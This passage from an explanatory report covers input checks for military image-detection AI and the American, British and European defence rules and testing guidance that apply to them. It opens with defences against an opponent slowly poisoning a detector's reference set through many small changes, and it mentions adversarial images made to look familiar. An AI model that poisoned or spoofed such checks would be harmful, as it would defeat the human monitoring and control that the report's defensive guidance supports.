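The most useful precaution is to compare every new version of the reference set with the original as well as with the previous version, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one that only the comparison with the original would show. A limit on how many images can come from one place or one week would force the opponent to spread the effort across more places and weeks. The independent label that each new image needs should come from someone who did not dismiss the original flag. The reviewer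 should also be able to approve a label and still reject the image, since a vehicle correctly labelled "truck" may have a suspicious cover that isn't safe to treat as normal. None of these precautions has had much public testing on military imagery.

### What defence rules ask for

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. For example, it covers a missile that picks out its target with an image detector, but not an unarmed camera drone. A system such as Maven, which links detections to strike orders, is harder to place. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it would take a new definition to treat such a chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

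For the weapons it covers, the directive comes close to prescribing a response to unfamiliar conditions. A system must complete its engagement within the time, area and other environmental limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. For an input check, that means withholding the output or asking a person.

The directive also requires the armed services to monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for new tests, and to design AI that withstands adversarial attacks and spoofing. An approved autonomous weapon may need senior approval again before fielding if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. A developer who retrains a detector for a new region therefore needs records showing how much has changed.

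This text dates from January 2023 and may soon be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised version appears to have been public by late October, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

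The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. It also calls for controllability, meaning that someone can monitor a system and correct it. An input check directly supports controllability but may count against robustness, because a system that withholds doubtful answers performs less of its task in unfamiliar conditions such as snow. A buyer should therefore specify whether withholding an answer in such conditions counts as a failure. The memorandum also says that no company may be able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule could apply to a supplier that updates a reference set remotely.

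American testing guidance is more detailed. In May 2024, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2024), announced four frameworks. Its slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), describe them as covering the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and realistic missions against realistic adversaries. All four matter for an input check, because an AUROC measured on stored images would satisfy only the model test. CDAO still listed the frameworks on its website in July 2026. It also asks organisations whether they have feedback loops to refine models as mission needs change.

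The frameworks are guidance. A separate Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It took effect in December 2024, and the department's developmental testing office issued a guidebook for earlier stages of testing in February 2025. The memorandum set a deadline of 3 October 2026 for further test methods, but these go through an internal review first and some may be classified.

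Practice appears uneven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Congress's audit office on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each in mid-2025. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Ten cases out of at least 378 can't represent the whole department, but it is still worrying that three didn't know whether outputs would be monitored, since monitoring inputs takes additional work.

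The principles come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that it is "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that supports their use is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. To keep its input check maintained, a programme should probably write the maintenance into the contract and budget for it, because central support may not arrive.

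Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to a guide developed with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, the first part is the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI in defence. The second part is a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, and was not publicly available in mid-2025. An outside supplier can read the first part but needs a contact in the ministry or at Dstl to see the toolkit.

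The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU countries, has made the most explicit public reference to unfamiliar inputs. Its *Trustworthiness Properties* recommends assessing reliability by measuring performance on familiar and slightly changed data, the ability to identify out-of-distribution data, the quality of confidence estimates and robustness to adversarial changes. These are separate measurements, so a buyer who uses the list should add a test with attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar.
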